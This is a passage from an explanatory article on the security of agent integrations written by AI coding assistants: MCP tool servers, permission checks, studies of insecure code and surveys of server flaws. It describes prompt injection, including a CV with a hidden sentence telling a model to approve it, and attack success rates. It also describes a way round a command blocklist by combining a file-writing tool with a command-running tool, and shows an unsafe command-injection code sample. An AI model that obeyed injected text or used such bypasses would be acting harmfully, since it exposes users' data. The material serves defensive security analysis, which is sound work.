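# AI coding assistants and the security of the agent integrations they write

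## What a coding assistant builds when it builds an agent

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or edits software on request. The simplest ones complete the line a programmer is typing, while the most capable plan, write, test and deploy a whole application from a plain-language description. Some of the applications people ask for are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that reads a file or searches a database.

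A language model on its own only produces text. Before it can use a mailbox or a database, someone has to write the code and configuration that connect it to tools, data, credentials and other systems. That layer is the agent integration, and coding assistants now write it routinely. One plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, activates when a user types "help me build an MCP server", a common part of an integration. Anthropic's listing for the plugin, *MCP Server Dev*, shows about 34,000 installs.

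### One request and its parts

Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks a coding assistant, "Build me an agent that answers customer emails and can look up orders." A working agent has several parts, most of which the owner did not mention.

The core of an agent is a loop, a short piece of code that calls the model repeatedly. Anthropic describes the cycle in the documentation for its agent-building kit. The program sends the model a prompt, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, a tool request, or both. The program runs the tool, sends back the result, and repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool. To request a tool, the model writes the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary code then runs the function, so the model never accesses a database directly.

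The prompt holds the standing instructions: how to address customers, when to look up an order, when to hand over to a person.

The functions an agent can call sit in a program called a tool server. Developers commonly build tool servers with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for agents to find and call these functions. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the standard, specifies the exchange. The agent's program asks the server for its tools and receives each tool's name, plain-language description and schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. The model picks a tool based on its description, and the program sends the tool's name and the arguments to the server.

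The configuration gives the loop the tool server's address and the credentials it needs, which are a token for the mailbox and a password for the order database. These credentials determine much of what the agent can do. If two shops ran identical code, but one used a password that can only read the orders table and the other used an administrator's password, the same mistake would do far more damage at the second shop.

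The last component is the permission checks, the code that decides whether a user or agent may perform a given action. Some checks belong in the tool server and others in the loop, where a developer can let certain tools run freely, require approval for others and block the rest. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, advises developers to compare a record's owner with the caller's identity on every call.

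An agent can run without a permission check. *Creating a customer service agent with client-side tools* (Albert, 2024), a recipe that Anthropic publishes for developers, builds an agent close to the shop's, with three tools that retrieve a customer's details, retrieve an order and cancel an order. Each tool takes an identification number and acts on whatever record matches, without checking who is asking. That is fine for a demonstration with two invented customers, and Albert points out that real functions would connect to a real database. But every test query in the recipe succeeds and would also succeed with a permission check in place, so the shop's owner could not tell the two versions apart by trying them out.

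The assistant may also add a skill file, which contains written instructions, and often commands, that an agent loads for a particular task. The shop's skill file might explain how to process a return. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) introduced a format in which the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at the start, then reads a skill's full text when a task seems to need it. A skill can also include scripts for the agent to run. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct an agent to leak data, and recommends installing skills only from trusted sources. It also hopes that agents will eventually write their own skills.

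Assistants already use skill files to build tool servers. Model Context Protocol's *Build with Agent Skills* recommends the set in Anthropic's plugin. With these loaded, an assistant asks sensible questions before it writes any code: what the server connects to, who will use it, how many operations it needs, what kind of interaction users need, and how it will log in to the service behind it. The plugin also includes guidance on security hardening. But the questions don't cover which customer may see which order, and deciding how the server logs in to the order database doesn't settle that.

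### One tool call, from email to database and back

Albert's recipe includes a record of one run, in which a customer asks for the status of order O2. The model selects the tool for order details and passes "O2" as the argument. The function returns the order's details (one Gadget B, $49.99, processing), and the model tells the customer that the order is processing. If the same call connected a real inbox to a real database, there would be five places where untrusted data meets authority.

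1. **The email enters the model's context**, the block of text the model reads at one time. Standing instructions, tool definitions, conversation, tool inputs and tool outputs all accumulate there. A stranger's words now sit in the same stretch of text as the owner's instructions.
2. **The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments.** The email largely determines both. In Albert's run the order number comes straight out of the customer's message.
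3. **The tool server puts the argument into a database query.** A value that began in a stranger's email is now one careless line of code away from becoming part of a command.
4. **The database runs the query under the server's credential.** It sees the shop's own password and will return anybody's order. Unless the server compares the order's owner with the sender of the email, the sender has in effect borrowed the shop's access to every customer's records.
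5. **The result returns to the context, and the reply goes out.** An order record can hold text that a customer typed, such as a delivery note, and the model reads that too. Then the agent sends an email in the shop's name.

The MCP standard covers several of these points. Servers must validate all inputs, implement access controls and sanitise outputs, and a human should always be able to deny a tool call. But whoever writes the software has to implement these measures. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of flaws in tool servers, notes that the protocol standardises the format of a call but does not enforce privilege boundaries. A server can skip all the security requirements and still answer calls correctly. When a coding assistant writes the server, the assistant or a person who checks its work has to make sure the requirements are met.

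### Code injection, prompt injection and the two together

Code injection is a flaw that lets input meant as data run as part of a command, query or page. It typically occurs in the third step above. If the tool server builds the text of a database query by pasting in the order number, the database receives a single string, with no sign of which part came from the customer. Input written in a certain way can then change what the query does. An introduction from Rutgers University describes the same pattern in shell commands, the text commands that control a computer's operating system.

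Parameterised queries fix the flaw completely for databases. The server sends the query with a placeholder and sends the value separately, so the database never interprets the value as an instruction. Other forms of the flaw have different fixes. For example, a tool that opens files can work out the full path first and reject anything outside the permitted folder.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing prompt injection to code injection is misleading. A database treats instructions and data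 differently, so a programmer can keep them separate with a parameterised query. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. It has no equivalent of the parameterised query, and David C thinks it may never have one.

Recent models resist most prompt injection attempts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives results from the testing firm Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against coding assistants. With no extra safeguards, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With each company's automated checks switched on, the figures were zero and 5.8%. However, the testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, not on any of the newer models. Even an attack with a low success rate may eventually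 work, because anyone can write to a shop's inbox as often as they like.

David C therefore advises assuming that the model can be fooled and using ordinary code to limit what the system can do as a result. He quotes a rule that a model processing a party's information should have only that party's privileges. For the shop, this means that while the agent handles a customer's email, it should be able to see only that customer's orders.

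The two flaws combine because the model fills in the arguments. Sun and colleagues describe how outside text steers the model towards a tool, the model writes arguments of the correct type, and the tool server passes them to code that runs commands, fetches web addresses or opens files. The attacker never contacts the server. Requiring the correct type also filters out little, as in Albert's recipe, where the order number is a "string" and can therefore be any text.

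So whoever can influence the model's text can influence what reaches the tool server. Programmers writing a tool server can easily miss this, because the arguments come from the agent, which looks like a trusted part of the same system. A programmer who would never paste a web form's contents into a query might do it with a value the model supplied. The established remedy, a parameterised query, works whatever the model passes to it. It does not address the fourth step, because a well-formed request for somebody else's order still needs a permission check.

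### How much of this anyone reads

A careful reviewer could catch a pasted-in query or a missing check, but how often someone reviews the code carefully depends on how people use the assistant. In February 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "vibe coding" for accepting AI-generated code with little inspection. People now use the term for almost any programming by conversation, but the narrower sense matters more for security. In that sense, a vibe-coded application is one that a coding assistant built almost entirely from plain-language requests, with little human review of the code.

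*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) surveys 142 studies and distinguishes six levels of autonomy by what a person still approves.

| Level | What the assistant does | What a person still approves |
|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| L1, guided generation | Writes fragments of code in answer to a prompt | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
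| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across files | Each set of changes |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, calls outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps |
| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, writes, tests and submits work without step-by-step approval | The finished outcome |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvements on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions |

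Jha and colleagues single out L3 and L4. At L3 the assistant begins to act, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or the servers that build the software. At L4 flaws can reach shared systems before anyone has checked them. The levels describe a way of working, so the same product can operate at L2 in the morning and L4 overnight. The shop's owner would at least see the code for the order lookup at L2, but at L4 would see only an agent that answers emails.

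Usage data suggest that coding assistants already decide most of the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made around 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. That an agent should look up orders is a planning decision, while how to build the query and whether to check that the order belongs to the sender are execution decisions. In sessions that produced code, people outside software jobs reached verified success 29% of the time, compared with 34% for people in software jobs. Success was judged on evidence such as passing tests, saved changes and the user's confirmation, and an agent that shows anyone's order to anyone could meet all of those criteria.

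Users also approve fewer individual steps themselves. In August 2026, when they were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, Anthropic made an automated check the default on most individual and team plans. In a company study, the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. But it screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and writing a new file with a missing permission check is none of these.

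The trend is not uniform. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting, in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Projects merged agent-written pull requests faster than human-written ones in every month, but the share of agent-written ones merged without review fell steadily. Projects appeared to decide when to skip review based on risk, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without it and 25% of their bug fixes. These projects have maintainers, though, while the shop's owner works alone and may have nobody to review a pull request.

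Security therefore depends heavily on what the assistant writes unprompted, and when it builds another AI system, it could plausibly repeat known unsafe patterns or avoid them. The remedies for code injection are old and well documented. SQL injection, the database form, has been around for nearly 30 years and is now rare on websites because better defaults spread. On the other hand, Jha and colleagues observe that the training of code-writing models rewards code that runs and satisfies the literal request, and the shop owner's request did not mention security. Tool servers are also a newer kind of software, with fewer good examples to learn from.

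## How often coding assistants write insecure code

Most public tests of what coding assistants write unprompted use ordinary software, such as a function that saves a file or displays a comment, and few include agent integrations. The general figures are still a reasonable place to start, because integrations contain plenty of ordinary code. The shop's order lookup, for example, is a database query. The figures vary widely, largely because the tests count different things.

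*Asleep at the Keyboard?*, a 2021 study by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues at New York University, was the first large measurement. They gave GitHub Copilot, then a new autocomplete tool, 89 unfinished programs, each of which stopped where a programmer could easily introduce a well-known flaw. About 40% of Copilot's 1,689 completions were vulnerable. That version of Copilot is long obsolete, so the figure doesn't describe current tools. But later tests mostly follow the same design, in which researchers choose tasks where a flaw is possible, don't mention security, and check the resulting code.

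### Veracode's 80 tasks

The most quoted series comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test. In each of 80 tasks, a model reads a comment describing a function and then completes the function. A programmer could write each one safely or unsafely. There are five tasks for every combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four kinds of flaw:

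- SQL injection, the database form of code injection.
- Cross-site scripting, in which a program puts untrusted text into a web page and a visitor's browser runs it as code.
- Log injection, in which untrusted text reaches a program's activity log unfiltered, so an outsider can forge entries.
- Weak cryptography, the use of an outdated encryption method that attackers can break.

Veracode's own scanner then looks for known flaws. The pass rate is the share of tasks in which it finds none.

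In Veracode's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), more than 100 models introduced security flaws in 45% of cases, for a pass rate of 55%. By summer 2026, the average pass rate had risen only to 56%, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the 11 models on the leaderboard scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the code compiled.

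The edition of 29 October 2026 was the first to show a clear gain. Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Vonk (2026), a software blogger, listed the new pass rates by type of flaw in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*. They appear here beside those from the year's two earlier editions.

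| Kind of flaw | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average as Veracode reports it | 55% | 56% | 62% |

A typical model gets security right about half the time overall, but its success varies by vulnerability. It usually avoids SQL injection and weak cryptography, and usually fails to prevent log injection and cross-site scripting. One likely reason is that a parameterised query is safe wherever the value came from, so a model that always writes one never has to work out whether the value is trustworthy. No equivalent habit prevents log injection. Vonk explains that somebody has to follow the data through the whole application, perhaps across several functions and a database, to see whether a user's text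 ends up in the log. Cross-site scripting can also require tracing data, but modern web frameworks neutralise text by default, and models trained on enough recent code may be learning the safe pattern.

This suggests that a coding assistant would probably use a parameterised query for the shop's order lookup, although about one SQL task in six still failed.

The six-point gain in October is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears, because Veracode tested 18 models that month and 11 in July, so the two averages cover different groups. The overall pass rates also don't match the breakdown by type of flaw. If each type has the same number of tasks, the four pass rates should average out to the overall rate. Vonk found that they average 50.4% in October, against a reported 62%. In the summer edition they average about 49%, against a reported 56%. The overall rate and the breakdown may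 cover different sets of models, but Veracode has not published the weighting.

The top score has risen by one percentage point in a year, from the 72% that Veracode (2025) reported for GPT-5 Mini the previous autumn to 73%. That is less than one task on the 80-task test, where each task is worth 1.25 points. Veracode overstated the gain by presenting 73% as breaking a previous high of 68%.

Veracode has a commercial interest in low pass rates, and it ends its July release by recommending its own scanning and repair products. That interest doesn't make the figures wrong. A bigger problem with applying them to coding assistants is that Veracode tests raw models, whereas a finished assistant adds its own instructions, can run its code, and may revise it before handing it over.

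### The product around the model

In May 2026, the security consultancy IOActive published *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), which tested 27 systems with 730 prompts. The systems included finished products such as the coding assistants Cursor, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex app. The prompts covered 27 programming languages and more than 200 categories of flaw, and none mentioned security. Automated detectors gave each answer two points if it was secure, one if its protections were incomplete, and none if it contained an exploitable flaw.

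On average the systems earned 59.8% of the available points. (The report also gives 58.1% and 58.9%, but the 27 scores it lists average 59.8%.) This is a share of points, so it isn't directly comparable to Veracode's 62%, which is a pass rate. Flood counts 52.6% of answers as fully secure, while the vulnerable answers in the ranking total 6,767 out of 19,710, or 34.3%. The same test could therefore be reported as 53%, 60% or 66% secure, depending on how one counts partial protection.

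Both models scored higher inside a coding product than when Flood called them directly. GPT-5.4 rose from 59.5% to 78.7% in the Codex app, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code. If that holds generally, tests of raw models understate the security of the code people get from an assistant. But this comparison covers only two products, and the size of the gain differed a lot between them.

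Some of the ranking is hard to believe. StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, came fourth with 62.8%, ahead of GPT-5.4 called directly. Newer models may have made almost no progress on security, but the scoring could also favor weaker models. It doesn't measure whether the code works, and a short or incomplete answer contains less for the detectors to flag.

The results for single categories also need care, because some come from very few prompts. Each system answered each prompt once, so a category with 27 results comes from one prompt. Flood reports that 70.4% of answers were vulnerable to injection into PostgreSQL, a common database. This seems to contradict Veracode's results for SQL injection, but it is based on only 27 results. The finding that 98.8% of answers lacked rate limiting, a cap on how many requests a client can make, is based on three prompts. The evidence on containers,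 the packages in which developers deploy software, is better because it comes from 30 prompts, and 70.2% of the 810 results were vulnerable. Configuration for deployment and cloud services generally scored about 20 points below other code, which matters for agents because an agent integration is partly configuration.

Flood also ran 20 models five times each, at a setting that makes their output more varied. A model's overall score typically moved by 6.65 points between its best and worst run. Individual tests were much less stable, and in 13.8% of them the same model wrote fully secure code in one run and fully vulnerable code in another. A gap of two or three points between models on a single run is therefore weak evidence that one writes safer code. A developer who gets safe code from a prompt once also can't count on getting it the next time.

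### Why whole applications have different flaws

In December 2025 the security company Tenzai gave the same assignments to five coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin. Each agent built three applications. Tenzai found 69 flaws in the 15 applications, with between 13 and 16 from each agent.

None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw, according to the abstract of Tenzai's talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026). Yet all five agents introduced server-side request forgery, in which a server fetches any web address a user supplies, even one inside a private network that the user can't reach directly. The fix is to check each address against a list of permitted destinations and to block internal ones. A standard library can't supply that list, because the permitted destinations depend on what the application is for. Agents often have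 a tool that fetches web pages, so the same mistake is easy to make in a tool server.

Tenzai found no cross-site scripting, while models failed more than 80% of Veracode's tasks on that flaw. The results can both be right because Tenzai counted what an attacker could exploit in complete applications, while Veracode flags code that looks unsafe. According to Tenzai's abstract, the agents' code often didn't sanitise input, which is roughly what Veracode's scanner would flag. But the agents also used front-end frameworks, the libraries that build what a user sees in the browser, and those frameworks neutralised the text before it could do harm. Veracode scans a single function, which may have no framework around it.

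Cross-site scripting remains a risk because the unsanitised text is still in the database, and a second program that displays it without such a framework would be vulnerable. In an agent integration, the tool server mostly returns data to a model and has no web page of its own, so a front-end framework can't make up for checks the server lacks.

DryRun Security, which sells a code-scanning tool, found similar problems when it had Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini each build a family allergy tracker and a multiplayer racing game, adding features one pull request at a time. *The 87 Percent Problem* (2026) reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability, with 143 security issues in all. Many were logic or authorisation errors, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. One example is a game that never checks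 on the server whether a player can afford an item.

Scanners that search for known bad patterns miss errors like these, because no single line looks wrong. Every figure in this section that comes from automated detection has this limitation. Veracode's test covers four kinds of flaw, and a missing permission check isn't one of them.

### The same code, five headline rates

A made-up example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a coding assistant builds ten agents like the shop's. Building each agent takes ten tasks, and each task produces 50 lines of code, so there are 100 tasks and 5,000 lines. Only 20 of the tasks involve anything sensitive, such as a customer's text or a password. A careful reviewer finds 12 flaws, all in code from nine of the sensitive tasks. Six of the ten agents have at least one flaw.

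| What one counts | Calculation | Result | Who counts in a similar way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks, out of all tasks | 9 of 100 | 9% | None of the tests above |
| Flawed tasks, out of sensitive tasks | 9 of 20 | 45% | New York University, Veracode |
| Applications with at least one flaw | 6 of 10 | 60% | DryRun, which found no fully secure application |
| Flaws per application | 12 ÷ 10 | 1.2 | Tenzai, with 4.6 |
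| Flaws per thousand lines | 12 ÷ 5 | 2.4 | None of the tests above |

All five results describe the same code. "AI code is 91% secure" and "60% of AI-built agents are vulnerable" would both be accurate headlines.

The failure rate depends on which tasks the tester picks. Veracode's tasks all give the model a chance to introduce a security flaw, which is sensible for comparing models. But most code in a typical program never handles passwords or untrusted input, so a 45% failure rate on these tasks doesn't mean that 45% of everything an assistant writes is flawed, though people sometimes read it that way.

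The share of applications with at least one flaw depends heavily on their size. If each task has a 9% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that an application with *n* tasks has at least one is 1 − 0.91ⁿ. That is 61% for ten tasks and 94% for 30, although the rate per task is the same. A finding that nearly every vibe-coded application contains a flaw is therefore compatible with a fairly low rate per task, and would probably also hold for a lot of human-written software.

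Counting flaws per thousand lines corrects for code size but makes padded code look safer. If the assistant had written the same functions in 100 lines each, with the same 12 flaws, the rate would fall from 2.4 to 1.2.

The measured rate of insecure code also depends on whether code that doesn't work is counted. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested 12 coding agents on 186 tasks from real projects. With the agent program SWE-agent and the model Claude 4 Sonnet, 57% of solutions worked, but only 11.8% both worked and were secure. This means 79% of the working solutions were insecure, which is closer to what a user would experience, since people tend to throw away code that doesn't run. The model is more than a year old, so neither the 11.8% nor the 79% describes current assistants.

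None of these rates reflects severity. A missing cap on requests counts as one flaw, and so does an order lookup that serves anyone's records, though the lookup is clearly more serious for the shop's owner.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab start instead with flaws found in released software. Their project, *Vibe Security Radar*, scans public security advisories for CVEs, which are numbered entries in a shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. When an advisory links to a fix, the fix shows which lines were at fault, and the software's change history shows which commit (a saved set of changes) introduced them. The researchers then look for signs that an AI tool wrote that commit.

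The monthly count rose from six CVEs in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The project's dashboard listed 78 CVEs for the period from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, including 43 of high or critical severity.

The 78 cases are less than 0.2% of the 46,831 advisories the dashboard covers, but that doesn't mean AI tools cause almost no vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the confirmed cases, 74 at the time, are a lower bound. In the rest, the team could not detect AI involvement, which doesn't mean that a person wrote the code. Only 24% of the advisories on the dashboard come with a fix, so most give the team nothing to trace.

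Zhao's example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the team can confidently attribute only about 20 to AI because most traces of AI are gone from the project's history. From projects like this, Zhao estimates that the true number of cases is five to ten times the detected number, or roughly 370 to 740 when 74 had been detected. This is a rough guess, since nobody knows how typical OpenClaw is and people may have introduced some of its flaws.

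The rise from six to 35 isn't evidence that assistants are getting worse, because the count would also go up if people used assistants for more code, if more researchers looked for flaws in it, or if more tools began to leave a signature.

Signatures also distort comparisons between tools. Claude Code leaves a clear mark in the record of each commit, while suggestions that a programmer accepts from Copilot while typing leave none. Suppose two tools each cause 50 vulnerabilities, but one signs all its commits and the other signs a tenth of them. The radar would find 50 cases for the first tool and five for the second. Kapernikov's *Vibe Coding Security Debt* reports 49 CVEs for Claude Code and 15 for Copilot, and warns that these numbers don't reflect the actual distribution of risk. A ranking by CVEs partly measures how often each tool signs its commits. A company could improve its tool's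 ranking by removing the signature, which would make flaws harder to trace without making the code any safer.

The radar shows that flaws written by coding assistants reach released software despite any review. Laboratory tests can't show this, because nobody deploys the code written for them.

### No human baseline

None of the tests above gave the same tasks to human programmers under the same conditions. Veracode's data therefore don't show whether a typical developer, given the same comment and no reminder about security, would fail more or less often than the models, which failed 45% of the time. Models fail the log injection tasks almost nine times in ten, but developers might often fail them too, since many have never heard of log injection.

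*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* comes closest to a comparison between agents and human developers. Its tasks are realistic because they all come from places where human developers once made a security mistake. But choosing tasks this way means the results can't show whether agents or humans write safer code. The agents scored 11.8%, and the original developers would score zero because the tasks were selected from their failures. A set of tasks that people had handled safely would make the humans look better instead.

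Without a human baseline, these figures don't show whether assistants write more or less secure code than people do, or whether a company would have fewer vulnerabilities if it banned them. A fair test would give people and assistants the same tasks and the same time, and have reviewers judge the code without knowing who wrote it. Even this test would measure only the rate of mistakes, and the total number of flaws also depends on how much code is written. If assistants and people made mistakes at the same rate, but assistants let a company produce three times as much code, the company would end up with about three times as many flaws.

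The right comparison also depends on who is using the assistant. A software company can compare it with its own developers. The shop's owner can't program and might never have hired anyone to build the agent, so the realistic alternatives are a commercial product or no agent at all. A comparison with human programmers would not be enough to decide whether to connect the agent to the order database.

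## Flaws in tool servers, and whether AI authorship predicts them

Several research groups have searched public tool servers for security flaws, which gives more direct evidence about agent integrations than testing ordinary code does. Their figures range from 7% to 86% of servers, mostly because they count different things. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro also tried to identify which servers AI had helped to write. They found signs of AI-generated code in 42.6% of the projects with confirmed flaws, against an estimate of at least 20% for all projects, but this is much weaker evidence of a link than the gap suggests.

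### What a careless server does with an argument

The most serious flaws in tool servers occur where the server passes an argument from the model to something more powerful, such as a database, the file system or the network. Because outside text can steer the model, the server should treat every argument as untrusted input.

Command injection is code injection that targets a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Snyk's *Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection* gives a small example, a tool server that the security company made vulnerable on purpose. Its only tool looks up packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. If a developer asks the agent when a package last had a release, the model passes the package's name to the tool, which adds the name after "npm view" and sends the resulting line to the shell.

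In a shell, certain punctuation characters end one command and begin another. If the supposed name contains one, the shell runs whatever follows it as a new command, with the permissions of the person who started the server. On a developer's laptop, those permissions often cover access keys, credentials and a company's code.

The safe form makes two changes:

```js
// Unsafe: the shell interprets the whole line, including the name
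execSync(`npm view ${packageName}`);

// Safe: check the name, then pass it separately, without a shell
const validName = /^(@[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*\/)?[a-z0-9][a-z0-9._-]*$/;
if (!validName.test(packageName)) throw new Error("Invalid package name");
execFileSync("npm", ["view", packageName]);
```

The last line starts npm directly and passes the name as a separate argument, so punctuation in the name has no special meaning, as with a placeholder in a parameterised query. The tool still needs to check the name, because npm could treat a value that starts with a hyphen as an option. The check matters even more on Windows, where npm normally starts through a shell. It lists the characters it permits because a list of dangerous ones would be easy to get wrong. A tool that looks up only a handful of packages could accept only those names.

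SQL injection is the same mistake with a database, and a parameterised query fixes it for the shop's order lookup. Parameters aren't enough in two common cases in tool servers. A placeholder can stand for a value, such as an order number, but not for a table name, so if the model chooses which table to read, the server should check that choice against a list of permitted tables. Other tools are meant to run queries and accept a whole query as their argument. No part of such a query is fixed, so the protection has to come from the database account, which should be able to read only the tables the agent needs.

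Path traversal affects tools that open files. Suppose the shop's server has a tool that reads product manuals. It adds a filename from the model to the path of the manuals folder and opens the result. But the filename can include steps that lead out of that folder, so the tool may open any file its account can read.

The safe version works out the file's final location, following any links to other places on the disk, and then checks that this location is inside the manuals folder. Checking the path as the model wrote it isn't enough, because a harmless-looking path can lead outside the folder. Checking only that the final location begins with "/shop/manuals" isn't enough either, because that would accept a file in "/shop/manuals-private".

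A tool's description may state a limit that the code doesn't enforce. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) found that a tool could describe a file path as confined to a workspace and still open files outside it. During testing, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine.

Server-side request forgery can expose credentials as well as pages on a private network. A tool server on a rented cloud machine may reach an internal address that supplies the machine's own credentials. The server returns whatever it fetches to the model, which may include it in a reply.

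A list of permitted destinations is the simplest fix, but a tool for general web browsing can't use one. It should look up the IP address for each URL, refuse private and internal addresses, and connect only to the address it checked. It has to repeat the check after every redirect, since a public page can redirect the request to an internal one.

Checking each tool separately can miss flaws that arise when tools are used together. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The command tool refuses anything on a list of dangerous commands, but it checks only the command's text, not the contents of any file the command runs. A forbidden operation can therefore run if it is in a file that the file tool wrote. Running both tools in an isolated environment, where neither can reach anything valuable,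 limits the damage. This kind of flaw seems especially easy to introduce with a coding assistant, because a user may request the two tools weeks apart, and each request looks harmless.

### How common the flaws are

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, collected 1,899 open-source servers. They excluded projects with fewer than ten stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and ran SonarQube, a standard scanner, on the remaining 583. They reported general vulnerabilities in 42 of those (7.2%).

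Half of the affected servers had exposed credentials, such as an OpenAI key in the code. The results list eight kinds of flaw, none of which is command injection, SQL injection, path traversal or server-side request forgery, so the 7.2% figure does not measure how common those four are. The figure also includes some software that does much more than serve tools. The only five servers with more than five flaws each were all larger applications that had added MCP as an extra feature, and 85% of their flaws were in deployment files.

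At the other extreme, *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) flagged at least one weakness in 191 of 222 popular Python servers, or 86%. Missing authorisation was the most common finding, at 30% of the total, and missing authentication made up another 15%. Whether these are real flaws depends on how people run the server. A server that answers only a program on the same developer's laptop may not need a login. SQL injection made up 6.7% of the findings, and 82 servers showed possible path traversal.

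The 86% figure is based on scanner results that nobody checked manually. Claude wrote some of the search rules, and the researchers corrected those rules until they ran without errors, but that doesn't show that every match is a real flaw.

Ananto and colleagues instead ran the servers. They began with 1,404 that offered at least one tool, but only 273 could complete a tool call in the test environment. The others failed to build, crashed, or needed an account or database that the researchers didn't have. A program then sent each tool a stream of unusual inputs and checked for unsafe effects, such as opening a file outside the permitted folder. It reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers rejected 103 of these and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 verified flaws in 118 servers, or 43% of those tested.

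Most of the 253 are probably minor. They include 115 cases of reflected output, in which a tool returns part of its input without neutralising it. This can do harm if a program later displays the result as a web page. Another 58 are log injection, which Ananto and colleagues consider low impact when the log is only for debugging. The more worrying flaws are 64 cases of path traversal, seven of server-side request forgery, five in which a tool could send out a sensitive file, and three of command injection. (The last of the 253 is a leftover temporary file.)

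They found no SQL injection, probably because of how they selected servers. A server that needs a database can't do much in a test environment without one, so the test excluded many of the servers where SQL injection could occur.

Log injection and unescaped output are also the flaws that models most often failed to prevent in Veracode's tests. One would expect this overlap whether AI wrote many of these servers or people wrote them and overlooked the same flaws. Ananto and colleagues did not record who wrote the code.

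| Study | Servers tested | What counts | Share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 with at least ten stars | Flaws from one scanner, often exposed credentials | 7.2% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 that ran in a test environment | Flaws that researchers verified, many of them minor | 43% |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 popular Python servers | Anything that a scanner flagged | 86% |

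Differences in method alone can produce gaps nearly this wide. Ananto and colleagues ran five other analysis tools on the same 273 servers. Each tool flagged between 46 and 119 servers (17% to 44%), and together they flagged 198 (73%). Of the three studies' figures, the 43% is the best evidence that real servers contain real flaws, because people checked each one. But it covers only servers that work without a login or a database, and the shop's server needs both.

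A newer search by Zha and colleagues covered 10,121 servers, far more than any of these three, and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. They checked 150 of the reports by hand and confirmed 124, or 83%, including 19 of the 20 that involved a combination of tools. The 83% is a share of the checked reports, not of servers, and Zha and colleagues warn against treating their counts as prevalence.

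Published vulnerability records show yet another mix of flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) identified 24 flaws in MCP software among the CVEs published by February 2026. Most were high or critical severity, and the majority were command injection, path traversal or remote code execution (running one's own code on someone else's machine). Command injection is common in these records but accounts for only three of the 253 flaws that Ananto and colleagues verified. A likely reason is that people are more willing to go through the process of publishing a CVE for a serious flaw than for an unescaped character in a log. The records also cover few servers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) added flaws from projects' own security notices and still found only 53, in 45 servers.

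### Trend Micro's search of 19,000 repositories

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe using AI agents to search more than 19,000 repositories of open-source tool servers, then checking some of the results by hand.

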